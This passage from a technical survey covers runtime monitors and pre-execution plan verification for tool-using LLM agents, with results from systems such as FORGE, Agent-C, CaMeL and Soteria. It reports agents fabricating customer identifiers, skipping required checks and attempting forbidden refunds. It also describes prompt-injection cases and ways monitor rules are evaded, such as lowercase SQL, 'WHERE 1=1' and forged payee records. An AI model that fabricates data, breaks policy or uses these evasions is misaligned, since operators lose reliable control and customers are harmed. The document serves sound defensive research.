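He and colleagues checked coverage by reading each policy clause by clause. They required at least one formula for every rule about changing data that a program could enforce from the trace. This check finds missing formulas but can miss wrong ones. For example, the airline pays compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. As printed, one formula requires the amount to be either 100 or 50 times the number of passengers, and another requires the flight to have been cancelled or delayed. Nothing connects the amount to the reason, so an agent that pays $100 per passenger for a delay satisfies both formulas.

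The cancellation formula has a similar gap because it accepts any insured booking, although the insurance covers only certain reasons for cancelling. A formula over tool calls cannot check the reason if the customer gives it only in conversation. A stricter coverage check would identify which part of a formula, if any, tests each condition in a clause.

Rules can also conflict. The calendar agent must email attendees after every update, but Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer might block all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. An agent that lists events to find a scheduling conflict then cannot reschedule anything without breaking a rule. Each rule looks sensible alone, so a reviewer could easily miss the problem.

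A program can search for such conflicts. Doshi and colleagues modelled their calendar agent in Alloy, a language whose analyzer examines every possible trace up to a fixed length. The analyzer quickly found traces that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. With the rules in place, it still found traces in which the agent created an event, rescheduled it and emailed the participants, which showed that the rules did not forbid everything. These results apply only to the model of the agent and to traces within the length limit.

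The same kind of analysis shows that some formulas are redundant. Six of the retail formulas require the agent to look up an order before making a particular kind of change. Six others require that such a lookup showed the right order status, which already implies the lookup. The 33 formulas therefore contain at most 27 independent rules. The redundancy does no harm at runtime, but it makes the number of formulas a poor measure of how much a specification covers.

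A trivial rule is one that no trace can violate. A rule that applies to "every call to X" is satisfied whenever there are no calls to X. If the rule misspelled the name of the cancellation tool, it would therefore always be satisfied, and a monitor would approve every cancellation. Requiring at least one trace that violates the rule catches this mistake. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) automates checks of this type for rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. A model drafts the rules from the agent's instructions and tool definitions. Ordinary software then rejects drafts with syntax errors, mismatches with the tool definitions, contradictions or trivial rules. Finally, a second model checks whether the remaining rules match the original text. This is the only step that checks meaning, and it can make mistakes.

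The most direct test of meaning is a set of short traces that a person has labelled as allowed or forbidden. For the flown-status formula, a useful set would be:

| Trace | Correct verdict | Formula's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check RES123: true. Cancel RES123. | Allow | Allow |
| Cancel RES123. | Deny | Deny |
| Cancel RES123. Check RES123: true. | Deny | Deny |
| Check RES456: true. Cancel RES123. | Deny | Deny |
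| Check RES123: false. Cancel RES123. | Deny | Deny |
| Check RES123: true. Check RES123: false. Cancel RES123. | Deny | Allow |

Several of these traces guard one part of the formula each. If somebody deleted c′.rid = c.rid, for example, the formula would wrongly allow the trace with RES456. The last trace exposes a real omission. It could occur if a flight departs during a long conversation, and the formula allows the cancellation because a successful check exists somewhere before it. Adding one more condition corrects this:

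¬∃d : NoFlown. c′ ≺ d ∧ d ≺ c ∧ d.rid = c.rid ∧ d.r = false

This means that no check d on the same reservation returned false between the successful check and the cancellation.

Recorded runs are another source of traces, but benchmark scores cannot be used to label them. In one of He and colleagues' airline runs, the agent cancelled two reservations without checking whether any flights on either one had already been flown. It received full credit because the database ended in the expected state.

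Labelled traces are especially useful for rules that match text. Three of the Toolathlon formulas, as printed, would give the wrong result on simple examples. One forbids database queries that contain "DROP TABLE", but database languages generally accept the same command in lower case. Another requires every DELETE query to contain "WHERE", but a query with "WHERE 1=1" meets that condition and still deletes every row. The third is too strict because it denies any terminal command that contains both "rm", the command for deleting files, and a protected file extension such as ".csv". It would block `python format.py sales.csv` because "format" contains "rm".

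## How a monitor checks each tool call

A correct formula has no effect on an agent until some program evaluates it while the agent is working. A runtime monitor does this in the gap between the model's request for a tool call and the call itself:

1. The runtime holds the proposed call, with its tool a and arguments x.
2. The monitor appends (a, x) to the trace σ and leaves the result empty, because the tool has not run yet.
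3. It collects any other facts that the rules need, such as who the user is or who owns an order.
4. It evaluates every rule on the extended trace.
5. If no rule forbids the call, the tool runs and its result completes the new entry. If a rule forbids it, the runtime blocks the call and tells the model why. If a rule requires a person's approval, the call waits for the answer.

When the monitor blocks a call, it has to remove the call from the trace or mark it as never run. Otherwise, a blocked identity check might satisfy a rule that requires an identity check before a later call.

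The operator must also decide what happens when rules disagree or when none applies. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE, in which a denial overrides any permission and the operator chooses a default for calls that no rule covers. Denying by default is safer because a tool added later would otherwise be unrestricted. When several agents act at once, FORGE also waits until its record includes everything that led to the proposed call.

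### Two refunds

Suppose the airline agent can issue refunds, and the amount must come from a lookup of the same reservation. A simple version of the rule requires the refund to equal the price in the lookup's result:

∀c : Refund. ∃c′ : Lookup. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c.amount = c′.r.price

A customer with two bookings asks for both to be refunded:

| Step | Proposed call | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
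| 1 | Look up RES123 | Allow | Price $420 |
| 2 | Look up RES456 | Allow | Price $180 |
| 3 | Refund $420 for RES123 | Allow | Refund issued |
| 4 | Refund $420 for RES456 | Block | None |
| 5 | Refund $180 for RES456 | Allow | Refund issued |

At step 3, the monitor searches the trace for a lookup of RES123 and finds one with a matching price. At step 4, it finds only one lookup of RES456, which returned $180, so no entry meets all the conditions and the monitor blocks the payment. The trace does contain $420, but that is the price of RES123. Without the condition c′.rid = c.rid, the monitor would have let the agent pay $240 too much. The runtime returns the reason for the block, and the agent corrects the amount.

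The rule blocks a legitimate refund of half the fare, because $90 does not match the $180 fare. It also allows the agent to refund RES123 twice, because the same lookup satisfies the rule both times. A separate rule against repeated refunds would prevent the second payment.

Checks like these take very little time. *AgentSpec* (2025), another monitor, took an average of 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate a rule's conditions for agents that write code, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds on average. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE had a median delay of 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. The model's response to a block takes longer. In one of FORGE's tests, mean run time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, partly because the model had to reconsider after denials.

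### Why a monitor can enforce safety but not liveness

In "Enforceable Security Policies" (2000), Fred Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if it observes a program one step at a time and its only power is to stop the program. He showed that it can enforce only safety properties. The argument is short:

1. Suppose a run violates the policy. The monitor must stop it after some finite number of steps.
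2. At that moment the monitor has only the steps so far, and cannot know how the program would have continued.
3. It would therefore stop every other run that begins with the same steps. If the monitor never stops a run that complies, all of those runs must violate the policy.
4. So every violation has a finite beginning that nothing afterwards can repair, and that is the definition of a safety property.

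Schneider described such a monitor as a state machine. When the flown-status rule is applied to a single reservation, the machine starts in the state "unchecked" and moves to "checked" when a check returns true. Only the state "checked" has a transition for a cancellation, so the monitor stops a cancellation in any other state.

The tool calls made so far can never establish a violation of a liveness property such as "the agent eventually emails the customer", because the agent could still send the email later. The monitor therefore never has grounds to stop the agent, and stopping it before it sends the email would guarantee that the email is never sent.

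A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can prevent the step that violates it. A rule that the agent must answer within ten seconds is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider also excluded information flow in its strict sense. Whether a secret influenced an email depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a single trace doesn't contain that information. Monitors for agents instead cautiously assume that everything the model has read influences its output.

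Most agent monitors are slightly more powerful than Schneider's, since they refuse one call and let the agent continue. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors able to insert and suppress actions can enforce some properties beyond safety.

A duty to act can also have a deadline earlier than the end of the session. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) replaces "must eventually respond" with "must respond within K steps" by adding a counter to the monitor. The counter starts at K when the duty arises, falls by one at each step, and resets when the response comes. If it runs out, the monitor enters a violation state that it never leaves, so the property becomes "never enter the violation state". In one example, a traffic rule gives a self-driving car 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, to move off once the light is green and the way is clear.

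If the airline agent had to email the customer within three calls of changing a flight, a monitor could refuse any call except the email once only one call remained. The monitor could not write the email itself unless a plan verified in advance already contained that step.

### Conditions on the proposed call

Monitors differ most in what their rules can refer to. AgentSpec and Progent mainly use conditions on the proposed call. An AgentSpec rule has a triggering event, conditions, and a response, which can run a prescribed action or have the model examine its own plan. Progent controls an agent's privileges call by call.

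*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rules for these monitors, such as a cap on the amount of a transfer or a list of permitted tools. A $500 cap would not help the airline with the refunds above, because each $420 refund is below it. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can add custom code that records earlier calls, but every application then needs its own code, which is hard to audit or reuse.

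Palumbo and colleagues classify both systems as deterministic, meaning that text written by an attacker cannot change the monitor's verdict on a given tool call. This presumably does not apply to AgentSpec's option of having the model examine itself, since the outcome then depends on the model.

Conditions of this type can still prevent many violations. Kamath and colleagues ran AgentSpec as a baseline on τ-bench with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Average conformance was 37.79% without a guardrail and 82.27% with AgentSpec.

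### Temporal rules checked during generation

Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues' own system, has rules about the order of tool calls. Its rule language includes Before, After and Seq, which requires one call to be followed by another, as well as the quantifiers "for all" and "exists". One retail rule lets the agent open an order only if it has already found the customer's account by email and the order belongs to that account. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card, and the monitor checks this against the order record.

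While the model is still producing a call, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into a formula and gives it to an SMT solver. With an open-weight model, Agent-C generates the tool's name and then each argument, and uses the solver to check whether the extended trace can satisfy the rules. If it cannot, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name, and the model generates again from there. Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities that this requires, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts again. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error message that the model receives before its next step.

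The tests used the airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, along with adversarial versions in which the simulated customer tries to make the agent break a rule. In one, a customer insists on a refund to a PayPal account although she paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund when the rule was only in its prompt. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human.

Conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. A monitor that blocks every violation of its formulas will score 100% when conformance is measured with those same formulas, so utility, the share of tasks completed in compliance with the policy, is more informative. Utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The gain was larger for Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, whose utility on retail tasks was 25.52% alone, 37.39% with AgentSpec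 and 53.31% with Agent-C. With DynaGuard, which has a language model judge the agent's output against the policy, its utility fell to 9.57%.

### Rules over provenance

When several agents work at the same time, the order of log entries does not show which events influenced which, so FORGE records a graph. Its nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results, and an edge runs from one event to a later one that may depend on it. A message written by a language model depends on every message in the model's prompt.

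The rules are in Datalog, a database query language whose rules can refer to themselves. Two of them define what it means for an event to be tainted by untrusted input:

Tainted(e) ← UntrustedInput(e)

Tainted(e) ← DependsOn(e, e′), Tainted(e′)

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Taint therefore spreads along chains of dependencies of any length and from one agent to another. A similar pair of rules tracks secrets, and a final rule denies any external email that is both tainted and secret. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document that contains an injected instruction, then reads a confidential file and tries to email an outsider. Both labels reach the email through the graph, so FORGE blocks it. If the agent had read only the vendor's document, the email would go out.

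Palumbo and colleagues call this graph conservative because a superfluous edge can only cause more blocking. That is true for rules that forbid a dependency, but each extra edge makes a rule that requires one easier to satisfy. At step 4 of the refund example, the agent had read the results of both lookups, so in a graph like FORGE's the $420 refund for RES456 depends on the lookup of RES456. A rule that required only this dependency would allow the refund, so the monitor has to compare the amounts to block it.

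Recording messages also lets FORGE's airline rules parse a customer's reason for cancelling. The formulas over tool calls could not check this reason because the customer gives it only in conversation. The operator must then trust the parsing too, even though people can phrase a reason in many ways.

FORGE's guarantee assumes complete mediation and accurate records, and it does not cover actions outside the monitored tools and network libraries. Within those limits, FORGE did well in two small tests:

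- **Secret files.** An agent based on GPT-4.1-mini summarized documents, some of which contained an injected instruction to leak a secret. With only a warning in its prompt, it leaked the secret in all five trials. With FORGE it leaked nothing and still completed every legitimate task.
- **Drug safety.** Five cooperating agents based on GPT-4.1 searched drug labels for evidence of side effects, and needed a supervisor's approval for access. They made 40 unauthorized accesses in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct either way. Mean run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, because blocked agents had to ask for approval and try again.

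A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. The agent, running on GPT-4o, went through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs five times. In all four configurations below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that comes with the benchmark.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
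|---|---|---|---|
| No further defence | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The information-flow rules block any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted content. The provenance rules check whether the user requested the action and where its target came from. With them, the agent completes nearly twice as many tasks as with the information-flow rules, at almost the same level of security. It completes more tasks still with the tool filter, in which a model picks the permitted tools based on the user's request. Compared with the filter, the provenance rules prevent about two more attacks in every hundred, but the agent completes about eleven fewer ordinary tasks in every hundred. An operator whose agent moves money may accept that tradeoff, but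 the filter looks like the better choice for many other uses.

### What the trace has to record

An expressive rule language is of little use if the trace lacks the facts that the rules refer to. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits. The runs came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks built from tool calls that each look harmless. Five general rules required prior approval for deletions, removal of protections, payments, data exports, and changes to devices or settings.

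The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%), and two other monitors that replayed the same log flagged the same 347. On AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but they also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In 52.4% of the successful attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it came at that call.

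Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on how common attacks are. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, only about 2.4% of alarms would be real at the AgentDojo rates. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking.

The false alarms came from the recorded runs, not the logic. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so a rule that required one before any payment flagged every payment. A list of keywords would have given the same results. The user in AgentDojo sends a single message at the start and has no later turn to approve anything. In τ-bench, where the policy tells the agent to ask for confirmation, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained an approval before the agent changed any data. None of the attack collections recorded real times, so they can't be used to test a rule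 such as "approval within the last 24 hours".

History helped where the recordings contained it. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule that flagged every payment detected 79.2% of successful attacks and fired on 44.0% of harmless runs. Flagging only payments to recipients who had not appeared earlier in the account data lowered these rates to 70.0% and 24.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs, but the improvement also held in 700 runs pooled from many models.

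Kekatos and colleagues tested the refined rule by adding one line to each flagged run that presented the attacker's account in the format of a genuine record, and 94.0% of those runs then passed. They changed the rule to accept a payee only from the result of a lookup that the agent itself had made. None of the altered runs passed after that, and the rule flagged the same number of attacks and harmless runs as before. The refund formula has the same protection because it takes the price from the result of a particular call. Neither rule helps if the attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup.

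### What blocking costs

Replayed runs cannot show what an agent does after a monitor blocks a call. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 2,970 live runs on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The monitor was the same language model as the agent under a different prompt, not a formal monitor. It reviewed each proposed call and sent back its objections. After three rejections the last proposal ran anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs.

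For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the reviewer intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant calls. But when it had the policy rules in its prompt, only 0.6% of those tasks ended correctly and without a violation. The best result in any setting with a reviewer was 5.3%.

The same study gives good reasons to doubt that blocking caused the tasks to fail. Even without a reviewer, only 0% to 2.6% of tasks ended safely and correctly. GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.2% of retail tasks without the reviewer and 21.5% with it. Runs in which nothing went wrong succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs whose only problem was a rejection.

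The agents completed tasks, but nearly always with a violation. Most often they made up the details that identify a customer. In one run without a reviewer, a user hesitated to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test database accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

Nearly all of the retail tasks that GPT-OSS-20B completed under review still contained a violation of this kind, so the reviewer must have approved most such violations. The 94.1% therefore probably covers only the types of violation that the reviewer could recognize. Sah and colleagues note that a reviewer working from text cannot easily tell where an identifier came from, and they propose a program that rejects any identifier absent from earlier tool results. Dantas and colleagues feature this result prominently in their survey, but they point out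 that it rests on a single study and needs replication.

The reviewed agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as the unreviewed agent, partly because only they had a separate planning step.

Newer monitors have avoided such low rates. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-Bench with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The airline gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked something, and success in those rose by 31.1 percentage points. Blocking with a clear reason apparently helped the models correct mistakes that would have failed the task. However, Gemini's airline success fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

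These models are far stronger than the two in Sah and colleagues' study, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement is due to the monitor. Blocking also still interferes with legitimate tasks that need actions a rule forbids. This is probably why FORGE's provenance rules lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks on AgentDojo by 21 percentage points.

A monitor can also warn the agent instead of blocking it. Wang and Wei tried this with GPT-4o-mini in a simulated household, where a typical rule forbids leaving the kitchen for more than a set time while the stove is on. They recorded 30 runs of each task and reduced each moment to a state described by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove was on. They then estimated how likely the agent was to move from each state to every other. During a new run, the monitor uses these estimates to calculate the probability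 that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If that probability falls below a threshold, set to 0.9 here, the monitor either ends the run or adds a warning to the model's prompt.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Ending the run | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The warning reduced unsafe runs by 65.37% relative to the unmonitored agent, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks. Without a monitor, the unsafe-run and task-completion rates add up to 100%, so each run seems to have ended either unsafely or with the task done. With warnings, about 38% of runs ended safely but without completing the task. When the monitor could end the run, this rose to about 87%.

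The model can ignore a warning, so this method lowers the risk of breaking the rule but does not enforce it. The estimates are also rough. Wang and Wei used 30 recorded runs in the household setting, and they calculate that a formal bound on the estimates' error, covering every property the monitor might check, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

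## How a plan is verified before it runs

A monitor allows or blocks each call without information about what the agent will do next. If the agent writes its whole plan as a program before it acts, a verifier can examine every path through that program, including paths the run would never take. The agent gets access to its tools only if the plan passes.

### Generate, verify, then execute

Meijer proposes a general rule that an agent's model should write its workflow before any tool runs. In his email example, the assistant read the inbox and obeyed an instruction it found there. Under the rule, before any tool fetches mail, the model writes a workflow that gets the emails, summarizes them, and returns the summary. An email can still distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the workflow.

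The model can still write a bad plan, because it reads the user's request and the tool descriptions first. Meijer gives the example of a mail tool whose description includes an instruction to send summaries of all emails to an outside address. A model that follows the instruction will include a sending step in its plan. To catch this, the operator writes a rule that data from the mail-fetching tool must not reach the body of a message to an outside address. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, rejects the plan if it finds a path that would break this rule.

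The verifier needs a plan that it can read. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an account of a later talk by Meijer, explains that postponing execution is not enough, because if the model returns opaque executable code, the verifier can stop it but cannot examine its steps. The plan therefore has to be data that spells out each operation and what follows it. In the article's example, a plan reads a file, and the rule forbids deleting files. The verifier must establish that the rest of the plan deletes nothing, whatever the file contains.

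Tool contracts let the verifier check what a plan achieves as well as where its data goes, but if a contract is incomplete, the verifier can approve a harmful plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model writes a plan that deletes every file matching \*.txt. If the task only requires those two files to be gone afterwards, the plan counts as correct. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. The one he gives for the deletion tool requires files that do not match the pattern to remain untouched. The plan still meets that condition, because it deletes only files that match \*.txt. To rule the plan out, the task needs its own frame condition requiring every file except foo.txt and bar.txt to survive.

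Meijer expects that some checks will still have to happen at run time. He had no measurements of how planning before acting affects an agent's performance, but some are available for later systems.

### Following data through a running plan

A fixed list of steps does not protect the values that the steps use. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker in the channel can't add a step to the plan but can post a false address for Bob. The plan then runs as written and sends the message to the attacker.

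CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is designed for this problem. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged language model receives the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined language model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
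4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

In the example, the address comes from the quarantined model, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient denies the message. By then, the plan has already read the channel and called the quarantined model. Here that only wastes work, but an earlier step in another plan might have made a change that the interpreter cannot undo.

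CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, moves part of this check ahead of execution. It translates the Python plan into a finite-state model and gives each variable a level of trust. A value calculated from others gets the level of its least trusted input. A model checker called nuXmv then examines every path. In the temporal logic that it uses, the rule about recipients is

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

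where AG means "in every state on every path". The rule fails for this plan, so CaMeLoT rejects it before any tool runs and sends the failing path to the privileged model for a repair. No rewording can make an address from the channel trusted, so the repaired plan would have to get it from somewhere else, for instance from the user.

CaMeLoT can check fewer facts than CaMeL because some are not available before the plan runs. For example, a calendar entry is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but the author is unknown until the agent opens the entry, so CaMeLoT has to treat it as untrusted. Of the 28 CaMeL policies for tools with side effects in the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeLoT could fully check 22 in advance. The other six depend on facts such as who can read a shared file when the tool is called, and CaMeL still checks those during the run.

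Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. Both completed 42 tasks, both blocked 17, and both failed 22 because the plan did not do what the user had asked. They disagreed on the other 16, mostly because CaMeL used run-time facts to block plans. Every blocked task was a legitimate request, so the policies block a considerable amount of legitimate work even without an attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of information flow in agents, reports that CaMeL's utility halves when its policy checks are on.

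Systems of this type also need a separate policy for each tool. *SPA* (2026) notes that their guarantees therefore depend on all of those policies being correct and complete, whereas a single rule about data flow would apply to every tool.

### Letting a compiler check the code

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, use the compiler of an existing programming language, Scala 3, as the verifier. A developer writes an ordinary program that contains calls of the form

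agent[T](task)

where the task is a request in English and T is the type of the expected result, such as a whole number. When the program reaches such a call, a model writes Scala code for the task. The compiler checks this code as if the developer had typed it at that point. If it passes, it runs. If it fails, the model receives the compiler's error messages and tries again.

The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, an account has a balance of 100, and the agent's task is to subtract 50 and return the new balance. The model writes code that would subtract 50 but then return a sentence instead of a number. A language that checks types only at runtime would change the balance before finding the error. LACUNA rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again.

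Capture checking, an optional Scala feature, also limits what the code may do. To read a file or use the network, code must hold a capability, a value that grants that permission. If the developer provides a file capability but no network capability, the model's code can read the file but cannot send its contents anywhere, even if the model follows an injected instruction to do so.

The compiler does not check whether the code does the right thing. With an ordinary cancellation tool, a program that cancels RES123 without checking whether it has been flown still passes the type checker. The compiler would reject the program if the tool required a NotFlown(r) value, but it cannot enforce a rule that nobody has built into a type. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an injected instruction can still misuse a capability that the task legitimately needs. In 949 attacked runs on AgentDojo, seven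 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini.

LACUNA also made the agents less successful at ordinary work. On 392 tasks from τ²-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with normal tool calls. A loss of 14 percentage points would matter to most operators, though the paper calls these results "on par". With LACUNA, the model has to write valid Scala, and the compiler rejected 22.4% of its code on retail tasks. The compiler rejected 89% of the code that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, wrote for telecom tasks.

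Although people describe all of these systems as checking an agent in advance, they differ in what they check and when:

| System | Before execution | During execution |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No policy check on the plan | The origin and permitted readers of each argument |
| CaMeLoT | The order of calls, required calls, and the origin of arguments where the plan reveals it | CaMeL's checks |
| LACUNA | Names, types and capabilities in each piece of code, just before that piece runs | Limits on time and on nested calls |
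| Soteria | Tool contracts, progress and policy rules on every path of the plan | The same contracts and rules on each call |

LACUNA checks a long task one piece of code at a time, just before each piece runs. If the compiler rejects the fifth piece, the effects of the first four remain.

### A plan as states and guarded transitions

Soteria, a system built by He and colleagues, checks plans against the same trace formulas that its monitor uses. Dantas and colleagues found no study in their survey that offered advance guarantees for plans an agent assembles while it works. They suggested verifying reusable plan templates and then checking each plan built from them, an approach close to Soteria's design.

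The model writes a Soteria plan in a small language based on Python. A plan consists of states joined by transitions. Each transition performs at most one action, such as a tool call, and then moves to another state. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition that must hold before the plan may take that transition. Every path ends either in an accepting state, where the agent has completed the task, or in a halting state, where it cannot safely continue.

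He and colleagues illustrate this with a plan for cancelling RES123 under the airline's flown-status and 24-hour rules. With h for the number of hours since the booking, the plan is:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Look up the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | Calculate h | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | None | DO_CANCEL if h ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancel the reservation | DONE |
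| DONE | None | Accepting state |
| NOT_PERMITTED | None | Halting state |

The plan enforces the 24-hour rule but never checks whether the customer has flown.

The verifier cannot try every possible reservation, so it works with symbolic states. The symbolic state Σ(s) is a logical formula that covers all the values the plan's variables could have on reaching state s. The verifier calculates it by moving forward through the plan. For a transition from s to s′ with guard g, the new formula is

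Σ(s′) = δ(Σ(s) ∧ g)

where δ adds whatever the action establishes. After a tool call, that is the tool's postcondition. In this plan, Σ(CHECK_RULES) combines the postconditions of the lookup and the time calculation. Σ(DO_CANCEL) adds h ≤ 24, while Σ(NOT_PERMITTED) adds h > 24. Where several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or".

### Three checks and one failure

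Soteria turns its checks into logical statements that must hold for all possible values and sends them to Dafny, an automated program verifier. The cancellation plan passes the first two checks and fails the third.

**Tool contracts.** Every tool call must satisfy the tool's precondition P:

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(arguments)

The cancellation call passes if the tool requires only a valid reservation number, because the plan has the same requirement. Soteria's preconditions cover only a call's inputs, so this check cannot detect a missing earlier call.

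**Progress.** The plan must never get stuck. For each state that is not an end state, some values must be able to reach it, and at least one of its guards must hold for any values that do:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

At CHECK_RULES, the guards are h ≤ 24 and h > 24, which cover every value of h. If the model had written h < 24 and h > 24, the plan would stop when h was exactly 24 hours, and Dafny would report the gap.

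**Policy compliance.** Every path through the plan must satisfy every policy formula. The formulas refer to a trace, which doesn't exist before the plan runs, so the verifier keeps a stand-in, called ghost state, as it works through the plan. Ghost state contains a step counter, a log of calls for each tool the policies mention, and a record of which tools' results contributed to each variable. At each end state, Dafny must prove that the formulas hold for the logs accumulated along every path to it.

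The flown-status rule requires each entry in the cancellation log to have an earlier entry in the flown-status log with the same reservation number and the result "true". On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, the cancellation log is empty, so the rule holds. On the path to DONE, the cancellation log has one entry and the flown-status log has none, so Dafny reports an error and Soteria rejects the plan.

In the earlier example, the customer's booking, RES123, was 26 hours old, so this plan would have refused her request without breaking either rule, and a monitor would have found no fault in her session. Soteria still rejects the plan because it would break the flown-status rule for a customer who booked 12 hours ago.

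The model receives the name of the broken rule and repairs the plan. It can add a state that calls the flown-status tool after the lookup. Because the tool may return true or false, and the symbolic state has to allow for both, the plan also needs a guard that continues only if the result is true. The flown-status check is then at step 1, counting from zero, and the cancellation is at step 3. Both use the same reservation number, so Dafny can prove the formula on both paths.

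### What the verifier leaves to run time

The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts state. Plans cannot contain loops that return to an earlier state. CaMeLoT does accept loops, which it models as repeating any number of times, so it can reject safe plans.

Some steps need judgment, such as choosing a flight for a family. A Soteria plan can delegate such a step to a language model and require the answer to meet a condition, for instance that each chosen flight has enough seats. The verifier assumes the condition holds, and the runtime checks the actual answer. If the model repeatedly fails to meet the condition, the plan stops.

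Long plans are hard to write correctly, so Soteria has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellation. Each sub-plan has its own contract, and the model builds a plan mostly by combining them. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to eight. The verifier accepted 65 of 68 plans within the eight allowed retries, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans.

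Sub-plans make verification easier because the verifier relies on their contracts instead of checking their contents again. However, it seems that the verifier could then miss violations of rules that connect steps in different sub-plans. For example, one airline rule requires an agent that has looked up a reservation to check flown status before transferring the customer to a human. A sub-plan that only looks up a reservation satisfies this rule, and so does one that only transfers the customer, but running the first and then the second violates it.

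The monitor would catch this violation. Soteria checks every call against the formulas during execution, partly because some plans never pass in full. If the retries run out, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the model about the unverified rules. The model can also depart from a verified plan, because by default the plan is only guidance. After a blocked call, the plan gives the model other steps to try.

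Operators can choose a strict mode that runs only fully verified plans and allows only the calls the plan lists at each point. If the customer asks about a second reservation, RES456, just before the cancellation, the default mode allows the lookup because it breaks no rule, but strict mode blocks it. Strict mode probably suits a fixed payment procedure better than a conversation.

### Duties that a plan can include

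Plan verification can enforce duties that a monitor cannot, because a plan has an end. In Toolathlon's rule about reading back a file, every write must have a later read of the same path:

∀c : Write. ∃c′ : Read. c ≺ c′ ∧ c′.path = c.path

The verifier evaluates the formula at the end of each path. If any path contains a write without a later read, Soteria rejects the plan before the agent writes anything.

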